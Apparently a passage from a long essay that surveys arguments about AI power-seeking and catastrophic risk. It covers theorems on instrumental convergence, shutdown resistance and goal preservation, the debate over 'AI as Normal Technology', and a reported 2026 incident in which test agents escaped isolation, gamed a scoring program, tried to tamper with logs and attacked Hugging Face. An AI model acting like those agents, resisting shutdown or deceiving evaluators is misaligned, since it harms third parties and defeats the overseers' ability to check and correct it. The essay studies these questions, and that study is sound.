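| Stay on | Seize the power grid | 0.5 | 20% |

This AI stays on and calculates π. If the values are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so a random AI resists shutdown 80% of the time but seizes the grid only 20% of the time.

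The third bias is towards **preserving desires**. Suppose that Sia can either keep its present desires and later choose *a* or *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them lets Sia get whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of these three outcomes again come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, though Gallow doesn't claim that it holds in every decision.

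He finds no general bias towards the other items on the list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The result for survival is surprising because a dead agent has no choices. But Sia favours acts that might lead to more choices, even if they might also kill it. If the safe option leads to no further decisions, and surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another one, a random Sia is more likely to play roulette.

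Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but at best weakly supports the fear of catastrophe. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

That warning is correct, but it may not reassure anyone. The example's 20% chance that an AI would seize the power grid only reflects the table's five rows, so nobody should treat it as an estimate, though a 20% chance with a real AI would be terrifying.

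Gallow's third assumption is the most doubtful. An AI that wants digits of π would probably value similar futures similarly, and would prefer a million digits to a thousand however it got them. When readers of his draft questioned his choice of probabilities, Gallow replied that he had used the most natural ones he could find, and asked what they would use instead. The question is fair, because anyone who says that "most" goals favour power needs a way to count goals.

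### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues had proposed a way of counting in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. Roughly, they define a state's power as the average reward that the agent could expect to collect from then on:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

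Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the present state, $V^*(s)$ is the total reward from the best plan that starts there, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the rewards the agent might have. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, and a state from which the AI can pick any of the four activities and stick to it has a power of 0.8.

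To make "most" precise, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states. There are 120 ways to assign the table's five values to the five outcomes, and 96 of them give the highest value to an outcome other than shutdown. They prove more generally that if the options after one act include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many shuffles favour the first act as favour the second. They infer that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

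Thorstad raised five objections to theorems about power-seeking in 2024 and three in 2026. His simplest is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their agents would also gather resources at others' expense. By their definition of power, an AI that wants to save the whales also seeks power, because it wants to be able to save them.

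In another objection, designers replace the off switch with an imaginary Dreamland, a place that the AI can never leave and that contains sixteen harmless states such as counting sheep. The example then has twenty outcomes, sixteen of them in Dreamland, so by the same counting a random AI goes there 80% of the time. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because the AI would see that all sixteen states are much like being switched off, the number of states is weak evidence of what an AI will do, and the original argument fails too.

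This is a strong objection to arguments that count options, but Bostrom never relied on counting. His reason why an AI would avoid shutdown applies equally to Dreamland, because an AI couldn't pursue goals in the wider world from there.

Thorstad also asks why shuffled values should matter to an agent that doesn't have them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle would swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. His upbringing made him care about her, and the many other crimes he could commit don't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers don't choose an AI's goals at random.

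An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, also depends on what the AI cares about. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent won't mind draining resources from a region whose condition doesn't matter to it. This threatens people only if the AI doesn't care what happens where they live, and assuming that is close to assuming P2.

Thorstad notes that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned but wouldn't conquer the world to get it. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly mattered. He doubts that training will produce such an AI. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

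That answer is good evidence that the model understands why mass poisoning is wrong, but weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when a harmful shortcut was available. Thorstad's arguments still seriously weaken the claim that mathematics alone shows AI will seek dangerous amounts of power.

### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the idea that they will. He defines power as control over the probabilities of final outcomes. If one position offers every set of probabilities that another does, and more, it confers more power, and a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose it. If it also extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

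Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences for behaviour, because an agent may accept a risk to gain power. Suppose the best plan in a weak position is worth 0.6 to an AI, the best plan in a strong position 0.8, and failure 0. The AI should then accept up to a 25% chance of failure to reach the stronger position.

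Tarsney's results also support more of Bostrom's list than Gallow's do. An AI that survives can usually still do nothing, which is all it could do if it were destroyed, and it has other options too. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney admits that the case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

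But the comparison can fail when positions offer different kinds of control, as many do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In position B, it can raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others.

| Agent | Best expected value in A | Best expected value in B |
|---|---|---|
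| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers A because it wants to avoid one disaster, while the second prefers B because it wants one particular prize. Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless they know more about its goals. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

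Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little reason to prefer any other position, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to gain power. In a world where many agents hold one another in check, as people do now, the tendency would be much less useful for predicting what an AI will do. P3 is therefore more dangerous if P4 is already likely to be true, because weak oversight makes near-absolute power available.

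Gallow and Tarsney reach different results mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Suppose an AI could calculate a thousand digits of π on its own computers, or up to a million after seizing the power grid with no risk or other downside. Tarsney can treat the number of digits as the whole outcome. Seizing the grid then keeps every earlier outcome available and adds new ones, so an AI with randomly chosen goals is more likely to do it. For Gallow, "a thousand digits without the grid" and "a million digits with it" are separate courses of events with unrelated values, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

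Tarsney's description seems to fit an AI that developers reward only for results better, while Gallow's seems to fit one that also cares how it gets them. Real training may produce something in between, since developers also penalise some methods. Tarsney accepts that an AI might dislike power-seeking in itself, but he thinks someone who knows nothing about its goals should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

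The table sets out the remaining differences.

| | Gallow | Thorstad | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in his analysis | Random, and may concern the act as well as its result | Shaped by designers and training | Random, but only final outcomes matter |
| Does AI tend to seek power? | No general tendency, only biases that may overlap with it | Perhaps to some degree, but nobody has shown a catastrophic degree | Yes, if one option gives strictly more control; often unclear otherwise |
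| What the catastrophe argument still needs | Evidence about the desires that AI will have | A reason to expect extreme indifference to people | A defence of orthogonality and of the difficulty of alignment |

Thorstad and Tarsney could both be right, because Tarsney describes an AI whose goals are unknown, while Thorstad says people will know a good deal about the goals of AI they have trained. They disagree more about how much doubt should worry people. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be "more than enough to worry about", whereas Thorstad wants an argument that the tendency to seek power would be catastrophic before he accepts the conclusion.

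### Two objections about reasons and time

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more likely, the answer depends on what the action is compared with. Resisting shutdown may improve an AI's chances of achieving its goal compared with being switched off, but not compared with persuading its operators to leave it on. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the claim that AIs with different goals would converge on dangerous behavior.

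A defender can reply that an agent doesn't need the concept of promotion to make a choice. Tarsney's agents compare the expected values of the positions open to them and choose the best one. But a defender who says this also concedes to Sharadin that a list of things that would help an AI doesn't show that any of them is its best option.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer fails in that way.

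The best reply is that an AI still has its original goals while it decides whether to let engineers rewrite them, so by agreeing it would knowingly ruin its chances of achieving them. Suppose a woman who wants to run a marathon in the afternoon takes a pill at breakfast that will remove the wish by noon. She isn't irrational to stay home after lunch, but at breakfast she still wanted to run, and she knowingly ruined her chances.

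Even so, an AI could have good reasons to accept a change to its goals. Bostrom lists several. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal. It might also simply want to become more compassionate.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face adds

All these papers rely on hypothetical agents, but in July 2026 real ones broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test made up of hacking problems. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated workspaces communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their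 cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

People who accept P3 can point out that nobody told the agents to attack a company or hide what they were doing. Access to computers, help from other agents and secrecy were useful for getting a good score, and many agents pursued them. An ordinary goal was enough to lead them to do this, as Bostrom predicted. The episode also weakens Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. One agent guessed that another was uploading malicious files and decided not to take part, so at least one could see the problem, but hundreds of others joined in.

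Thorstad and Gallow can reply that the attack involved only one goal, in a test that asked for hacking, so it doesn't show what AI with most other goals would do. If training had rewarded cheating, as the writers in Breakthrough Journal believe, the agents may have been repeating a habit instead of working out that power would be useful. They were also pursuing a better score, which is very different from seeking permanent control of humanity. Roughly 500 agents didn't join the attack, though some may never have had the chance.

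Researchers could help settle this by running controlled tests on the same agents, changing one thing at a time to see how often the agents still tried to gain access that nobody had given them.

| Change to the test | If the agents want access as a means | If cheating on hacking tests is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Set a different task, such as economic forecasting, in which extra access would help just as much | They seek it about as often | They seek it much less often |
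| Keep the hacking task, but let them find out that extra access can't improve their score | They stop | They often continue |

Neither test would show how far the agents would go, which is Thorstad's main question. To find out, researchers could keep the access equally useful while making it increasingly harmful to simulated people. If the agents stopped at minor harm, that would support his view that other values restrain the pursuit of power. He would have to explain why more capable agents would be different if these ones continued no matter how great the harm.

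METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder. For METR's own investigation, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the introduction to its report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). That was enough to establish much of what the agents did, but finding out why they did it would probably require the training records and many repeated tests.

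## AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who answered the pause letter in 2023, think people can keep AI under control without first working out its motives. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades and with people staying in charge.

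### From a new method to a changed economy

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through society, which can mean changing jobs, habits and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In his example, the product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

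Each stage has its own limits on speed. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Developing products takes time too. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which they drove, collected data and got better, but it took more than two decades because a crash does more harm than a lost game.

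One reason for the delay is what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it can be trusted to do every time. Suppose an AI agent books the right flight 95% of the time. A traveller who checks the booking may find it useful, but a travel agency with 10,000 customers a week would book the wrong flight for 500 of them. The essay gives the real example of a sepsis prediction tool that Epic, a health software company, sold to hospitals. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

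This is a good argument that AI will transform the economy slowly. It is a weaker objection to the "may come fast" part of P1, because a system could be dangerous before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and that did not require organisations to reorganise around AI first.

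### Power and control

Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. They add that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use it, not with people without it.

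Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. For people to lose control, a capable system must also gain a lot of power and then use it against them. Alignment research tries to make sure that even a powerful system wouldn't act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists many ways to control AI besides alignment. Auditors can test a system before release, and operators can monitor it afterwards. Circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can make its actions reversible and apply the security rule of "least privilege", giving it only the access its task requires. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win the business.

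This is a better objection to P4 than the popular idea of an off switch, because it gives engineers several things to build. But people using AI can match a hostile AI only if their own AI is on their side, which depends on P2.

Narayanan and Kapoor spend little time on P2 and P3. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals to do it. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. That convincingly answers the fear of a machine that takes orders too literally, but it doesn't work for a machine that behaves well only while it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch the deception. Those are real advantages, but nobody has shown that they are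 enough.

The table shows roughly how they divide the essay. The introduction and conclusion make up the rest.

| Part | Share of text | Main claims | What the claims bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Speed of progress | 24% | Products and adoption lag far behind new methods | P1, and P4 through the time people have to react |
| II. A world with advanced AI | 15% | Power matters more than intelligence, and control takes many forms | P1 and P4 |
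| III. Risks | 26% | Regulation can end races to cut safety; defences against misuse belong outside the model; catastrophic misalignment is speculative (about 6% of the essay) | P2 and P4; the misuse route |
| IV. Policy | 28% | Governments should build resilience instead of limiting who can have powerful AI | Mostly policy |

"AI as Normal Technology" devotes a little over a quarter of its space to policy, a far smaller share than the letters against SB 1047 do. It barely challenges P3, since its robot example shows only that the robot's owners would catch it. It gives P5 very little attention.

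Narayanan and Kapoor say their goal was "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and that answering counter-arguments point by point would have made the essay several times longer. This is a fair choice for an introduction, but it makes the view harder to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes their thesis as almost tautological and a very weak claim. Nobody denies that there are many steps between a new AI method and its effects on society. But someone can accept this and still reject the much stronger claim Part IV of the essay needs, namely that those steps will give people enough time and chances to prevent a catastrophe.

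### The reply from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, responded with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Scott Alexander. It disputes six theses, four mainly about facts and two about how to act when the facts are uncertain.

| Thesis under attack | Reply | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace, and AI companies, governments and armies matter most | Facts |
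| The outside world limits how fast AI can progress | Future AI may learn from much less data | Facts |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Extreme comparisons make sense, and nothing fixes the limit at human level | Facts, and the meaning of a word |
| Control is enough without alignment | It may hold weak systems but not a far more capable enemy | Facts |
| "Speculative" risks are a separate category that deserves less attention | The category is incoherent, and ignoring such risks invites disaster | Uncertainty |
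| Distant risks can wait | People often regret starting late, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance | Uncertainty |

The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These surveys must have used different questions. None of the figures measures how often AI changed what a doctor did, which would be more useful to know.

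For P4, careless users matter more than careful ones. The AI Futures Project points out that after an updated Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI took it down briefly and then put it back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to punish poor control, and cite Cruise, a self-driving car company that lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. But Cruise lost its licence because a regulator had the power to revoke it. Their own account of social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product, shows that a company can prosper with weaker safety.

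The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades of work because AI learns inefficiently from data, not because of a law of nature. This is partly right, but the teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, so the comparison understates how much data humans need. More efficient learning also wouldn't remove the delay when knowledge depends on new experiments, as with drug trials.

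**Control.** Ordinary computer security assumes that most attackers have limited time and money. A spy agency can't assume this, and some of its own staff may be working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks an adversarial superintelligence would be more like an enemy spy agency than a spammer. This comparison explains well why alignment would matter if such a system existed, but it takes the system's existence for granted. The group agrees that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, so this dispute about P4 is largely a dispute about P1.

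Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that the risk might really be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

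The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also rest on judgement. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. The group also cites March 2020, when some people expected Covid to keep spreading exponentially and others thought a pandemic was unlikely because most of the world rarely changes fast. Covid is a hand-picked example, and the group partly admits this by mentioning the comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing.

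The asteroid YR4 is a better reply to this point than Covid. Astronomers treated a 2% chance of impact as a reason to study the asteroid more closely, even though the true risk might have been zero. If misalignment is the same kind of risk, it deserves urgent research, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI's risks. The AI Futures Project is therefore a little unfair when it reads them as telling governments to ignore the risk, though it acknowledges that they don't explicitly recommend this.

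### Debates and common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point. They write in the guide that his reply "mostly talks past us" and that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. They prefer moderated conversations, like their debates with Kokotajlo. Kapoor has also debated Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters.

They respond to Alexander on two points. He had argued that evolution didn't push people to the limits of forecasting. They answer that they never meant biological limits, because people's abilities include their tools. He was also surprised that they said so little about AI improving itself. They answer that a better design can't overcome obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world testing. They don't directly answer the comparison with a spy agency, although the guide says that control without alignment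 "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The attack on Hugging Face counts against that remark, because the isolation that failed there is the kind of control the essay recommends.

Readers have also disagreed about what the pair deny. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the debate between Lifland and Kapoor, the pair don't necessarily rule out superintelligent AI, only its arrival within a few years. Yet the guide calls superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. This objection matters for P1 because Carlsmith's argument could still hold if powerful AI took a few decades to arrive.

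The two camps were closer than their essays suggested. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points on which they agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third AI 2027 forecaster.

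Both sides define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Most of their agreement depends on this definition. They think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. The three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Even if they are right, P1 could come true much sooner, because it requires AI to beat people only at the tasks that confer power.

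The statement also settles much of P2 for present systems. Its signatories agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. This is hard to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, which called deception a mere engineering problem seven months earlier. The remaining dispute is mostly about P1 and P4. The *AI 2027* team expects other forms of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help whether or not alignment succeeds.

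The two sides also want many of the same laws, including transparency requirements, independent audits and whistleblower protections. The AI Futures Project had already called its opponents "maybe 75% allies". They disagree about measures that would reduce one danger but make the other worse. Publishing model weights, for instance, spreads power, but nobody can then recall a dangerous system.

### Whether critics owe an answer to each premise

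A critic of a law can argue that its supporters have to prove their case, and that she doesn't have to disprove P1 to P5. The fullest defence of this position is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments explain restrictions on freedom, on the principle that governments shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The essay examines three possible sources for a probability that could meet this demand.

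An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to present AI. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

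That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters said almost zero.

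The essay uses a thought experiment to show how hard it is to tell whom to trust from a good record on other questions. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good, except that it never gives a probability below 1%. Suppose they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

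These numbers exaggerate the difficulty. If both people forecast the same events, luck affects them equally, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, so an organiser could ask only about such events. Someone who gives million-to-one events a 1% chance is even easier to catch. If that forecaster were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened. The real obstacle is the same lack of comparable cases, because the organiser would have to find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

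The essay also gives reasons why estimates might be too high. For example, people who believe AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Financial incentives could also push estimates down, since people who earn a living by building AI have a reason to believe it is safe.

A reply by an employee of Metaculus, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), defends forecasts of unusual events. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Some commentators said at the time that no invasion was coming, so this is good evidence that numerical forecasts can be more useful than commentary. But the forecasters could watch an army gather and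 draw on a long history of wars. The reply's stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor claim restricting AI would increase the risk, which they can't know without some model of the risk.

A critic can show that a licensing law is unjustified without refuting Carlsmith's argument. That is the best reason to think that critics don't have to answer each of its premises. But the lack of a good estimate of a risk doesn't prove that the risk is small.

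Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. But they apply this test unevenly to the risk of extinction. They mostly ask whether a policy would be worth having if the risk were negligible, and seldom whether it would be enough if the risk were large.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A resilience programme would cut the risk by a tenth and bring a net benefit of 1 unit even without AI. A licensing law would cut the risk by half but cost 5 units.

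| Chance of catastrophe | Value of resilience | Value of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | −5 |
| 1% | +2 | 0 |
| 10% | +11 | +45 |

Resilience never does harm, so it passes the test that licensing fails. But a government that can't tell whether the risk is 0% or 10% and chooses resilience alone is treating an unknown risk as a low one, and it gives up 34 units if the true figure is 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the last column assumes licensing works. They think it would leave fewer companies in the market, so a single flaw could affect everyone. If the law raised the risk by a tenth instead of halving it, its value in the bottom row would be −15. This is a serious reply, but it depends on what licensing would do, and they have no better data on that than their opponents do.

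Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom also covers only one kind of harm. A company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so doing nothing needs a justification too. The AI Futures Project adds that rules against biased AI rest on controversial beliefs too, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat bias as a serious problem.

The 2025 essay says that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together during the fight over SB 1047. It describes some of them as scholars and advocates who thought the government was exceeding its authority and who didn't share "the bill's unstated premises". The phrase "unstated premises" fits the clause about models acting with limited oversight better than the clauses about weapons and cyberattacks, which stated the feared harm plainly.

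Someone who says only that a restriction is unjustified can therefore rely on the burden-of-proof argument. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in 2025 and predicted that people would remain in control of AI. That prediction is a claim about P4, so it needs supporting reasons, and they gave several.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the 2025 essay one of the wisest things he had read about AI, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers in biology and hacking justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release.

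"AI as Normal Technology" considers an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. By these standards, California's SB 1047 was only partly extraordinary. It was precautionary and put duties on developers for attacks that other people might commit, but it went through the normal process and passed both houses of the legislature.

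Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures against biological attacks would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Measures against hackers would include paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

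The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. As in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor think this suits nuclear weapons better than AI, which has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps research. They also note that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

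"AI as Normal Technology" draws a hopeful lesson from tools that automatically search software for flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers. This is decent evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about biology, because defenders can't fix vulnerabilities in human bodies by sending out an update.

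In the second essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore gives little protection against misuse, and protection must come mostly from resilience. Yet they say that the federal government has done little to build resilience and is bad at the coordination it requires. If so, it is unfair to compare well-run resilience with badly run nonproliferation. A delay of a few months could also be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the case of voluntary tests before release.

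### How the predictions look in 2026

Thompson's economic evidence fits the normal view, but it is poor evidence for choosing between that view and *AI 2027*, because both sides expected ordinary economic figures in 2026. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had once looked easy to automate. The *AI 2027* team also expects AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and in the joint statement both sides said the world would probably look much the same in early 2029.

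Adoption inside AI companies is a better test. The AI Futures Project had argued that these companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and have every reason to use it quickly. Anthropic's figures on the rapid automation of its research support this, though the company was measuring itself. AI research is also an unusually easy setting for adoption, so the figures don't show that hospitals will adopt AI as quickly. They do suggest that slow diffusion elsewhere won't delay an intelligence explosion, if one is possible.

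Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the forecasters worked in teams with simple tools. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit on forecasting at the best human performance so far, since each generation of forecasters has improved on the last.

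Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is hard to refute. They object to tests in which a person gives a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than human fundraisers wouldn't prove them wrong. A fair test would have to make people do something they later regret, which few ethics committees would approve. Forecasting is easier to test, because organisers could give AI and teams of skilled people the same few hundred questions about elections and wars and compare the scores.

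In their joint statement, both sides doubted that AI would be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. If an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Alexander says, they were too cautious, at least about mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a proof needs no laboratory and harms nobody if it is wrong, so there are few outside constraints to slow progress. That fits their theory, but it also means that AI can advance quickly in any field where computers can check the work.

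Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they predict slow effects, not slow progress. But they admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Judging by the productivity figures available in 2026, AI self-improvement probably hadn't begun to accelerate on its own.

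## Whether policy stakes caused the increase

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the fight over SB 1047 brought sceptics of catastrophic AI risk together. But many of those sceptics' arguments are older than the bill, and some of the most careful ones came from people who were themselves worried about AI.

### Critics before 2023

Ben Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. In 2020 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a long interview in which he examined the arguments for prioritizing AI safety over other causes. He says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he recorded it about a year earlier. He jokingly lists "the obvious impossibility of building machines that are larger than humans" among his research topics, a reference to the 2017 spoof that Alexander later used against Pinker.

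Katja Grace, who had surveyed AI researchers about when machines would outperform people, also wrote from inside the field. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022), published on 31 August 2022, she stated the argument as fairly as she could and then gave "a list of holes" in it. The argument's first step is that superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are valuable, training may produce them by accident, and "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with weak goals will come to pursue them more strongly. One of her objections was that an AI might serve its interests better by working within society than by seizing power. Thorstad and Gallow later examined the same distinction between wanting power and trying to take it.

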